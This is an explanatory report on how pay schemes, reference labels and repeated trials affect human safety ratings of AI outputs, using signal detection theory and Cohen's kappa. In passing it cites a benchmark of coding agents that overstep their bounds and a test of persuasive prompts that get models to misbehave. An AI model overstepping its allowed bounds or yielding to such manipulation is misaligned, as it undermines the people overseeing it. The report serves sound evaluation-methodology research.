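# How rater pay and repeated trials affect human safety judgements of AI outputs

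## How a safety rating task works

In a safety rating task, a paid *rater* reads what an AI model wrote or did and judges whether it is safe. Raters may be crowdworkers from an online platform, contractors or experts. Each *item* they judge is one model output, together with the prompt or conversation that led to it. Tasks usually have a *single-pass design*, in which each rater sees each item once and the first answer stands.

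Besides the item itself, the amount of pay, the conditions attached to it, a second showing of the same item, and a long run of similar material can each change a rater's answer. When answers change, raters may have become better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, or they may just have become more inclined to call any output "unsafe". A raw count of unsafe verdicts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Decades ago, psychologists developed a method that can, mostly for other purposes, and it applies here with little change.

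### Who rates, and what the ratings are for

The choice of raters depends on the question. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of model safety in South Asian languages, eighteen people fluent in English and at least one Indic language labelled 3,000 model outputs. They worked from guidelines with definitions and examples, picked "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" or "ambiguous" from a dropdown list, and could write a justification for ambiguous cases. A senior reviewer settled the final labels. The six annotators for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable model behaviour, had a narrower task. Each read 30 responses and decided whether each response showed the one rubric violation assigned to it.

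Safety ratings are used to compare and train models. In a comparison, raters judge the outputs of several models on the same prompts, and the model with the lowest *flag rate*, the share of items that a rater calls unsafe, looks safest. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that hand-labelled data on toxicity and hate speech are used both to benchmark language models and to fine-tune them. A model fine-tuned on such data can therefore pick up the raters' habits.

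Recent papers mostly use human ratings to check automated judges, which are language models that label the outputs of other models. In *IndicSafe*, humans labelled 3,000 outputs, a 5% sample, and the rest had only GPT-4o's labels. *Chain of Risk* (2026) validated its judges with three human annotators and 80 samples. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took a human consensus as the standard for its judges, which rated chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The credibility of a large automated evaluation therefore often depends on a few hundred or a few thousand human answers, and anything that shifts those answers changes the standard used to check the judges.

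### One task from start to finish

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) describes its rating task in unusual detail, though it dates from 2023 and uses an even older chatbot, Google's LaMDA. The dataset has two parts. The smaller, DICES-350, is easier to follow because every rater judged every conversation.

People had held about 8,000 conversations with the chatbot, each at most five turns long, in which they tried to provoke it into an undesirable answer. The researchers drew 350 of these, deliberately balancing conversations already labelled safe with ones already labelled unsafe. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of outputs are unsafe, which matters a good deal for the calculations later in this report.

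Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States to fill twelve groups by age and ethnicity. Each rater signed a consent form warning that the conversations might contain offensive content. Aroyo and colleagues do not report how much they paid the raters. They also did not release the full rater guidelines, as Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) point out in *Annotation alignment*, a study that used DICES to test language models as annotators.

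The left panel showed the conversation with the chatbot's last reply highlighted, and the right panel showed the questions. The first question asked whether the conversation was legible, meaning in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. Sixteen safety questions followed, which concerned only the last reply, according to slides by Aroyo and colleagues. Eight dealt with harmful content, four with unfair bias, one with misinformation, one with political affiliation and two with breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements. Raters could answer "No" (safe), "Yes" (unsafe) or "Unsure".

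A fixed rule combined each rater's sixteen answers into one verdict. Any "Yes" made the conversation unsafe. If there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", the verdict was unsure, and the conversation was safe only if all sixteen answers were "No". Applying this rule to a long checklist pushes the verdict towards "unsafe", because one mistaken "Yes" is enough to decide it. If a rater wrongly answered "Yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one wrong "Yes" across sixteen questions would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

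After the work was done the researchers looked for careless raters. The median time for a conversation was 120 seconds, and they checked how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that. They also looked for people who had given every conversation the same label. They dropped 19 raters, which left 104 people and 36,400 verdicts: just over 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. (At two minutes each, 350 conversations come to nearly twelve hours of work per person.)

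The last step is to combine the raters' answers. A majority vote gives one label per conversation. Movva and colleagues instead kept the fraction of raters who said "unsafe", which distinguishes a conversation that 51% of raters called unsafe from one that 95% did. DICES-350 also contains labels from an in-house trust-and-safety expert, which a pool of five other experts verified. Researchers can use such labels as *reference labels*, the answers against which they score ratings as right or wrong, though in DICES the crowd's majority and the expert often differed.

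Before any exclusions, the dataset has 43,050 rows, one for each pairing of 350 conversations with 123 raters. Each rater rated each conversation only once, so the data don't show whether a rater would have answered the same way on another day.

### Three kinds of repetition

Papers on safety evaluation recommend repetition often, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models the same 876 harmful prompts twenty times each, varying the random seed and temperature (settings that control randomness in a model's output). For 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the response switched at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Automated judges labelled the responses, so the result reflects variation in the models and a little in the judges, and has no bearing on human raters.

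**Asking another rater** to judge the same output measures *between-rater agreement*, which is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters. DICES used far more, which makes the average rating very steady. When Movva and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.95 across the 350 conversations.

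In a *repeat trial*, a rater is shown an item they have already judged. Repeat trials measure *within-rater consistency*, which is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item again.

More raters cannot substitute for repeat trials. Suppose 40% of a large pool of raters flags an item as unsafe. Those raters may hold a firm view and would flag it every time, while the others never would. Or every rater may be unsure and would flag it 40% of the time. A single pass gives the same result in both cases, and adding raters would not change that. A team facing a firm split has to decide whose view counts, while a team facing unsure raters might reduce the wavering with clearer instructions or more time per item. Aroyo and colleagues say their own work had yet to distinguish sincerely held beliefs from noise caused by error or poor task design.

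### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, provides a way to separate better judgement from a greater readiness to say "unsafe". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Applied to safety rating, the theory treats each item as giving the rater some impression of how harmful it is. Unsafe items give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so the ranges for safe and unsafe items overlap and some safe items seem worse than some unsafe ones. The rater says "unsafe" whenever the impression passes a certain level, called the *threshold* (or the criterion in the psychological literature). The rater's *sensitivity* is the ability to tell unsafe items from safe ones whatever the flag rate, and is measured by how far apart the two ranges lie.

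Two proportions describe the rater's performance in full:

- the hit rate H, the share of truly unsafe items that the rater calls unsafe;
- the false-alarm rate F, the share of truly safe items that the rater calls unsafe.

A lower threshold raises both. A gain in sensitivity allows H to rise while F falls. The formulas are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The measure of sensitivity is d'. It is 0 for a rater who cannot tell the two kinds of item apart and grows with skill. The threshold measure, c, is 0 when the rater leans neither way, negative when the rater leans towards "unsafe" and positive when the rater leans towards "safe".

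Suppose that after a change in working conditions, a rater goes from H = 0.80 and F = 0.20 to H = 0.90 and F = 0.34. The rater now catches 90% of unsafe items instead of 80%, but also wrongly flags 34% of safe items instead of 20%. Sensitivity is almost unchanged, since d' was 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 before and is 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69 after. The threshold measure has fallen from 0 to −0.43, which means the rater is more willing to call an item unsafe.

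The effect on the results depends on how many items are unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 items are unsafe, the rater initially flags 80 unsafe items and 180 safe ones, 260 in all, and gets 800 items right. After the change, the rater flags 90 unsafe items and 306 safe ones, 396 in all, and gets 684 right. The flag rate rises from 26% to about 40%, and accuracy drops from 80% to about 68%. The right-hand column below shows the opposite shift, where the rater becomes more reluctant to flag items.

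| | Neutral | Readier to flag | Slower to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Threshold c | 0.00 | −0.43 | +0.43 |
| Flag rate, 10% of items unsafe | 26% | 40% | 16% |
| Accuracy, 10% of items unsafe | 80% | 68% | 88% |

The right-hand column is more worrying for anyone who judges a rating study by accuracy. Accuracy has risen by eight points with no gain in skill, and the rater now misses a third of the unsafe items. A rater who never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to select automated judges, criticises the use of accuracy on safety test sets for the same reason, since one class is often rare. It proposes averaging the rater's success rate on unsafe items with the rate on safe ones. This removes the reward for always choosing the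 common answer, but does not entirely remove the effect of the rater's threshold. In the table, balanced accuracy is 80% in the first column and 78% in the other two, although sensitivity is the same throughout.

Such threshold shifts are common outside safety rating. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same two formulas to refusals by 13 language models, counting refusal of an unsafe request as a hit. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Differences in d' between prompt types were smaller and less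 consistent. The two measures can therefore show different effects in the same data, but whether pay or repetition affects human raters similarly is a separate empirical question.

The method needs a right answer for every item, but that answer can come from something other than a sensory stimulus. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) applies the method to people's yes-or-no judgements of sentences, taking the right answers from linguistic theory. In its toy example, a participant accepts 20 of 25 acceptable sentences and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones, which gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of −0.29, a lean towards "yes". In safety rating, the right answers are the reference labels, and any mistakes in them affect both H and F.

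One technical limit is that d' is independent of the threshold only if both ranges of impressions follow a normal curve with equal spread. Researchers can test this with graded answers but not with yes-or-no answers, because each step on a graded scale acts as a separate threshold with its own H and F. A five-point scale, for example, gives four pairs of H and F. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as especially doubtful for some tasks. If the spreads are unequal, a pure threshold shift can show up as a small change in d'.

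The other limit arises when a batch has few items. A rater who flags all ten unsafe items in a batch has a hit rate (H) of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to both the number of unsafe items and the number of safe items. The rater's hit rate then becomes 10.5/11, or about 0.95. Hautus, whom Stanislaw and Todorov cite, found that this works reasonably well, and its advocates apply it to every rater, even when neither rate is 0 or 1.

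### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many rating studies have no reference labels, or prefer not to rely on them, and report agreement instead. The simplest figure is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It misleads badly when unsafe items are rare. Here are two raters who each flag 5 items out of 100:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
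| **Rater A: safe** | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 items, but 91 of those are items that neither flagged. At least one rater flagged each of the other 9 items, and both flagged only one of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ that would arise by chance if each rater kept the same flag rate but chose items without regard to the other:

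κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Both raters would say "unsafe" by chance on 0.05 × 0.05 of the items and "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95, so Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. If each rater had flagged half the items and they had still agreed on 92 of 100, Pₑ would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.84.

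The same thing happens in real data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automated classifiers that decide whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. On one group of cases, the classifiers agreed 82.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. On another, they agreed slightly less often, 80.8% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.42.

Correcting for chance can also understate agreement. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, an automated judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes such low scores largely to rarity. With almost no positive cases, chance agreement is close to 1, and a few disagreements are enough to make kappa negative. Medical statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes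 in 2x2 tables* works through examples in which observed agreement is high and kappa is low or negative. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures. This is sensible, but reporting the full two-by-two table is better because readers can compute the other figures from it.

Researchers also usually test automated judges with kappa. On the balanced sample in *Chain of Risk*, human annotators agreed with one another on final responses at a kappa of 0.68, and the automated judges agreed with the humans at 0.74. The paper treats this as support for using the judges in place of people. That inference depends on how well the humans agree, because a mediocre judge will look good by comparison if three tired or hurried annotators agree poorly.

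*Balanced Accuracy* raises a more basic objection, that agreement measures consistency and not correctness, since two raters can agree by making the same mistakes. Kappa, like accuracy, also depends on the raters' threshold for flagging. Suppose two raters have the hit and false-alarm rates in the table above, 10% of items are unsafe, and the raters make independent errors. When both are neutral, they agree on 68% of items and kappa is 0.17. When both become slower to flag, agreement rises to 79% and kappa to 0.21. When both become readier to flag, agreement falls to 58% and kappa to 0.12. Sensitivity is essentially the same in all three cases, so a team that saw agreement and kappa rise after changing its pay scheme could not conclude from those numbers alone that its raters had become better at recognising harm.

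## Choosing what to score the ratings against

Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d' all depend on knowing which items are unsafe. So does any claim that raters made mistakes, and so does an *accuracy bonus*, which is extra pay for matching reference labels. A team that offers this bonus must define "correct" before rating starts, and raters who want the money then have a reason to shift their answers towards that definition.

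Choosing a standard to score ratings against is easy when anyone can check the answer, such as whether a quotation appears in a document. It is harder for safety ratings, because whether a chatbot's reply is safe depends on who reads it, what they do next and how much risk is acceptable. Raters can't observe the first two, and reasonable people disagree about the third.

### Four kinds of reference label

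Ratings can be scored against a written policy applied by trained staff. The developer writes down what counts as unsafe, and a rating is wrong if it departs from that text. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests whether persuasive prompts can get models to misbehave in Indian languages, gave human annotators and an automated judge the same policy. Their agreement (kappa) on whether a response was safe or unsafe was between 0.81 and 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and it was lower on a graded scale. These figures measure agreement between people and a model, not among people, but they suggest that a written policy can lead different readers to similar verdicts. The expert labels in DICES are also this kind of standard, since the in-house experts who gave them define rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. If the policy overlooks a harm, a rater who correctly identifies it can be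 scored as wrong.

Ratings can be scored against expert consensus, which counts a rating as wrong if specialists would reject it. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), three annotators with backgrounds in psychology and mental health each labelled 800 counselling responses and took borderline cases to two clinical psychologists with doctorates. Consulting the psychologists helps only with cases an annotator recognises as borderline, because an annotator who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

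Labels that papers call "ground truth" sometimes come from a single annotator. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of language models as safety judges, one trained annotator sorted conversations into nine categories. Six language models did the same, and their kappa with the annotator was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels alongside the models' predictions, and the revised labels became the ground truth. Another language model that agrees with those labels may partly be agreeing with the six models.

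**The majority of raters.** A wrong rating is then simply a minority view. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, used majority votes among its 35 annotators to check GPT-4o's labels. The method is cheap and needs no policy, but the right answer can change when different people join the pool. (Some payment schemes skip the label and reward raters directly for agreeing with others, which the next section covers.)

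Researchers can score ratings against a fault they planted themselves. For example, they could take a sound reply about a medicine and change the dose to a lethal one. A rater who calls the altered reply safe has missed a real fault. However, the researchers can be certain only about the fault they planted. Knowing how an image was made, for instance, doesn't settle whether it would upset people. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) showed annotators an image that a model had generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". The red liquid was meant to be paint, but when giving reasons, annotators still ticked "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" 4 times. Some commented that viewers without the prompt would see blood.

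| Reference label | What a "wrong" rating means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The rater misread or ignored the policy | The policy may omit real harms |
| Expert consensus | Specialists would reject the rating | Specialists may not agree |
| Majority of raters | Most other raters answered differently | The answer depends on who was recruited |
| Known by construction | The rater missed a planted fault or imagined one | Many harms are hard to plant |

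The choice of reference can reverse a study's conclusion. In DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34% of conversations. The expert alone said "unsafe" on 30%, and the crowd alone on 4%. Suppose, for simplicity, that the expert called exactly half of the 350 conversations unsafe. With the expert as the reference, the crowd's majority has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, so the crowd seems to flag far too little (c = +0.83). With the crowd as the reference, the expert has a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, so the expert seems to flag too much (c = −0.35). A bonus for matching the expert labels would encourage these raters to flag more, but a bonus for matching the majority would not.

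### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Deferring to experts works only if the experts agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether mental health experts do in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote prompts that varied in clinical severity and in how openly the user described the problem, then collected 90 replies each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies without knowing which model wrote each one. They used eight five-point scales, two for potential harm and six for quality, with a written description of each level. They had first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

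The study's main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Jafari and colleagues followed a convention that treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Their results ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI's role, to 0.295, for active listening. The scales closest to ordinary safety rating were also poor, at 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556.

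Disagreement was greatest on replies to users with two serious symptoms, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where the spread was about 0.60 points from the average score. It was smallest on replies about ADHD, at 0.46 points.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that each was applying a different clinical philosophy. Rater A asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. Rater C stressed cultural context and how little an AI knows about its user. On the scale for an AI's limits, Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. On this account, more calibration would only have produced conformity, and an average of the three scores doesn't represent any rater's clinical judgement.

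The explanation is partly convincing for that scale. Rater C gave high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The rubric's level 4 required a "clear role statement", which allows both readings. Specifying whether the reminder had to be explicit would probably have closed much of the gap in scores, even if the two raters still disagreed about whether the rule was good.

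The explanation is weaker for the harm scales. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet the paper interprets Rater C's high averages (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) as meaning that Rater C saw the most harm. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, Rater C saw the least, which doesn't fit the description of a uniformly strict rater. All three also averaged 3.9 or more on severity, so most replies were rated near the safe end. The intraclass correlation drops when items are alike, even if raters differ by only a fraction of a point, much as kappa drops when unsafe items are rare.

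Only three psychiatrists rated the replies, all trained in the United States, and each scored each reply once. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how consistent each psychiatrist was, so some of the disagreement they attribute to philosophy could come from a psychiatrist scoring inconsistently. Even so, a team that used any one of these psychiatrists as its reference would have marked the other two wrong on many replies.

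### Who is in the crowd

The majority label also depends on who the raters are. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DICES in which the user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote among only these Black raters would therefore have produced an "unsafe" label, while a vote among only these White raters would not.

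The researchers chose that conversation as an illustration, and the pattern across the whole dataset is less clear-cut. Homan and colleagues modelled about 101,000 verdicts by 252 raters in the United States and India, allowing for each rater's general tendency to flag and each conversation's tendency to attract flags. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but combinations of the two did. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe".

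The estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict also rose with severity, from 20% on benign conversations to 53% on extreme ones for Indigenous raters, and by 11 percentage points for White raters. The estimate for Indigenous raters is uncertain because there were only ten of them. Age seems to have had an effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

These results do not rank groups by sensitivity. For one image in the study by Wang and colleagues, whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, every Black annotator said "safe" and every other annotator said "unsafe". Demographic group is also only a rough guide to any one person's answers, so a pool balanced by race, age and gender can still over-represent some views of what counts as harm. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters' individual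 behaviour or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did.

### Harms that the rubric missed

If a rubric has no option for a harm, the ratings won't record it. Wang and colleagues asked 637 annotators to judge about 50 images each, from a set of 1,000 made with prompts designed to provoke harmful output. Annotators rated how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, ticked reasons such as "violent" or "stereotype", and left 5,372 optional comments.

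Many comments described reactions that the listed categories didn't cover. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images that annotators had marked as not harmful. Some people found distorted faces disturbing or took them as a sign of pain, where a developer would see a rendering fault. Others judged the prompt despite being told to focus on the image, and remarked that a racist request had produced a harmless picture.

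Annotators also rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, and the gap differed between groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, White annotators gave average ratings of 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black annotators gave 1.09 and 1.23. If the only question in a rubric is "Is this harmful?", each rater has to decide whose harm to count.

The comments can't show how common these reactions are, because commenting was optional. Annotators left comments with only 16.8% of their ratings, and a third of annotators left none. Some of the omissions may also be deliberate, since a developer could reasonably want to measure image quality separately. Wang and colleagues propose comments as a supplement to policy-based evaluation.

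An annotator who flags a distorted face as harmful is wrong under the policy but may be reporting an honest reaction. A bonus for matching the policy gives that annotator a reason to stop reporting it. That is fine when the study is meant to apply the policy, but it makes the ratings misleading when the aim is to learn what people find harmful.

### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about how to handle this variation. The usual practice is to treat disagreement as noise around a right answer and reduce it with clearer guidelines, more raters or a majority vote. There are good reasons for this. A developer has to decide whether its model may give a certain reply, even when raters are split. Some raters are also careless, as the exclusion of 19 people from DICES-350 suggests. Jafari and colleagues, who mostly argue against this practice, cite simulations in which even a little random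 noise in preference labels badly damaged reward models, the models that learn to predict human preferences and then guide training.

The opposing view is that disagreement carries information about people's values and experience, which is lost when ratings are reduced to a single label. Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start, keeping the ratings separate by framework, and sending the most contested items for human review.

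*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the individual raters in DICES without taking a side, and distinguishes operational failures, ambiguous policy and differing values. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A rater who judges the whole conversation when asked only about the last reply needs better instructions. An ambiguous policy needs rewriting. Differing values require a decision about whose view should count, which training and pay cannot settle.

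Two items can be used to compare the views. The first is a clear breach, adapted from an example of the worst kind of error in the psychiatrists' rubric. A reply tells a user with psychosis that cold plunges cure it and that they should stop their medication. Suppose 5 raters in 100 call the reply safe. On the noise view, they were careless or didn't understand, and it is hard to think of a more charitable explanation. The reply would be unacceptable under all three psychiatrists' philosophies, because it could hurt someone, turns the user away from treatment, and ignores the limits of what an AI can know. Even on the information view, there is almost nothing worth preserving in these 5 ratings.

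The lynching-tree conversation is the borderline item. Treating its disagreement as noise means the 35 raters who said "safe" made a mistake. But carelessness should affect Black and White raters about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between 70% and 36%. The information view explains the gap better, but not completely. Some raters may have missed the historical reference, which would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than different values, and both groups were divided internally.

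A bonus on this item would pay raters to guess which side the team had taken. The team could change that by adding a rule, for instance that a chatbot must not play along with references to racial killings. The item would then have a right answer, so a bonus would be fair, but the ratings would measure how well people apply the rule rather than how they see the conversation.

An accuracy bonus therefore makes sense for items whose answer is settled before rating begins and doesn't depend on the rater's values: planted faults, plain breaches of a written policy and plainly harmless replies. The harmless replies are essential because if every paid item were unsafe, a rater could earn the full bonus by flagging everything. A team can mix these items, unmarked, with the rest as *golden questions*, which are items with a known reference label used to check or pay raters. One way to select them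 is to have several trained people label candidates independently, keep only those they all label the same way, and then drop any that divide a varied pilot group. The lynching-tree conversation would be dropped at that last step. For borderline items, it is better to pay raters a flat rate and keep every rater's answer.

Clear items mostly test whether a rater is paying attention and knows the policy, so a high score on them is weak evidence of good judgement in hard cases. Raters also can't see which items count towards the bonus, and may start guessing the team's preferred answer on borderline items too. The instructions should state that the bonus depends only on clear items and that the team wants raters' own views on the rest.

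## Choosing how to pay raters

A team can pay raters for their time, for finished items, or for answers that pass a check, such as matching a reference label. One way to see what a pay scheme encourages is to ask what raters would do if they wanted the most money for the least effort. Few raters are that calculating. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a mostly theoretical paper on people paid to compare model responses, attributes careless work to exhaustion and lack of expertise, without assuming bad faith. But tired raters also take short cuts, and the pay scheme determines which ones cost them money.

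### Pay by the hour or by the item

Hourly pay gives raters no reason to hurry or think hard, so the easiest course is to work slowly and give answers that attract no attention.

Online, "hourly" pay often means a fixed sum based on how long the task should take. For the perception experiments in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers $9 an hour but calculated the hours from the estimated average time for each part. Someone who finished in half that time earned $18 an hour. At the same rate, a DICES conversation expected to take two minutes would pay $0.30, and a rater who spent 30 seconds on each would make $36 an hour.

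Pay per item rewards raters for working fast, which favours whichever answer takes fewer clicks. If "unsafe" opens a box that asks for a reason and "safe" doesn't, raters earn more per minute by answering "safe", and the flag rate can fall even when the outputs are no less harmful. The remedy is to make both answers take the same amount of time.

Hourly and per-item pay don't depend on which answer a rater gives, so raters have no financial reason to guess what the team wants to hear. The drawback is that carelessness doesn't lower their pay unless the team catches it and drops them.

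### What raters earn without reading

A bonus can reward a rater for matching a reference label, another rater's answer, or their own earlier answer to the same item. The table below gives the expected bonus per checked item for two raters if each match earns $0.50 and 10% of the items are unsafe. One rater reads every item and has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. The other answers "safe" every time without reading.

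| The answer must match | Reads every item | Says "safe" unread |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label, 10% of golden questions unsafe | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| Reference label, half of golden questions unsafe | $0.40 | $0.25 |
| Another rater who reads every item | $0.34 | $0.37 |
| The rater's own earlier answer | $0.34 to $0.50 | $0.50 |

Reading pays better only in the second row. (The range in the last row depends on whether the rater makes mistakes on the same items both times.) Golden questions should be easier than the average item, which helps a little. A careful rater who gets 95% of them right earns $0.475, which is still only 2.5 cents more than a rater who reads nothing in the first row, and 22.5 cents more in the second. A team that draws its golden questions at random from ordinary traffic will therefore pay a rater who always answers "safe" almost as much as one who reads carefully.

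### Unequal penalties

The table penalizes both kinds of mistake equally. A team that worries more about missed harms may want to penalize them more, and it can work out how that would change a rater's answers.

Let a missed harm cost the rater M and a false alarm cost A, and let p be the rater's own estimate of the probability that the reference label is "unsafe". Saying "safe" is a mistake only if the item is unsafe, so it costs p × M on average. Saying "unsafe" costs (1 − p) × A. The rater does better to say "unsafe" when

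(1 − p) × A < p × M, which means p > A / (A + M)

If a missed harm and a false alarm cost the rater the same amount, the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed harm costs 40 cents and a false alarm costs 10 cents, the cut-off is 0.20, so the rater should flag some items they think are probably safe. The formula also covers schemes that never take money away, because a bonus the rater fails to earn counts as a cost.

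The estimate p depends on the item and also on how common unsafe items are among those that count for pay. If that share is π and the equal-spread assumption from the first section holds, the threshold that earns the most is

c = ln[(A / M) × (1 − π) / π] / d'

For a rater with d' = 1.68, this gives:

| Cost of a missed harm | Paid items that are unsafe | Cut-off for p | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
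|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Same as a false alarm | 10% | 0.50 | +1.31 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 4 times a false alarm | 50% | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 4 times a false alarm | 10% | 0.20 | +0.48 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The second row is the usual accuracy bonus on a realistic mix of items. A conscientious rater who understood the bonus perfectly would let two thirds of the unsafe items through and still be about 92% accurate. In the third row, the team balances its golden questions and also adds a heavy penalty for missed harms, which would lead raters to flag half of all safe items.

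Real raters don't do this calculation, and many won't know how common unsafe items are. The pay scheme still pushes them in a clear direction, but it shifts only their threshold for flagging an item. A team that wants a neutral threshold can use equal penalties with balanced golden questions. If it wants cautious raters, it can set unequal penalties, but the flag rate will then partly reflect those penalties and won't be comparable with the rate from a study that paid raters differently.

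### Paying for "cannot tell"

Many rating forms include an answer such as "unsure" or "cannot tell", but a bonus can easily discourage raters from using it. Suppose a correct "safe" or "unsafe" earns $0.10, while a wrong answer or "cannot tell" earns nothing. An undecided rater still expects $0.05 from a guess, and a rater with a slight leaning expects more, so raters who care about the money will always guess. Under this bonus, the "unsure" verdicts in DICES would become guesses, and a rater who put the chance of harm at 0.3 would record "safe".

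One fix is to pay raters for answering "cannot tell" as well. That answer must pay more than half the bonus to be worth choosing. At $0.06, a rater gains by choosing it whenever p is between 0.40 and 0.60. But $0.06 is also more than a blind guess earns on balanced golden questions, so raters who don't read the outputs earn the most by pressing "cannot tell" every time, and reading adds less to their pay.

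Charging for wrong answers works better. If a right answer earns B, a wrong one costs L and "cannot tell" earns nothing, a rater should commit to an answer only when at least L / (B + L) sure of it. If L is three times B, that threshold is 75%. A rater who always presses "cannot tell" earns no bonus. An employer who cannot take back money already paid can start each rater with an allowance and deduct from that. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites a scheme by Shah and Zhou that also encourages workers to answer only when confident and to skip the rest.

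In all of these schemes, "cannot tell" is never the right answer to a golden question, so raters who don't know which items affect the bonus may avoid that answer on every item. This is another reason to tell them that only clear items affect the bonus.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists use *principal-agent models* to study questions such as how large an accuracy bonus should be and how many checks it needs. In these models, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work whose quality it can't observe directly. Two papers with four authors in common (Liu, Wang and colleagues; Liu, Cai and colleagues) apply this approach to annotators who choose the better of two AI responses.

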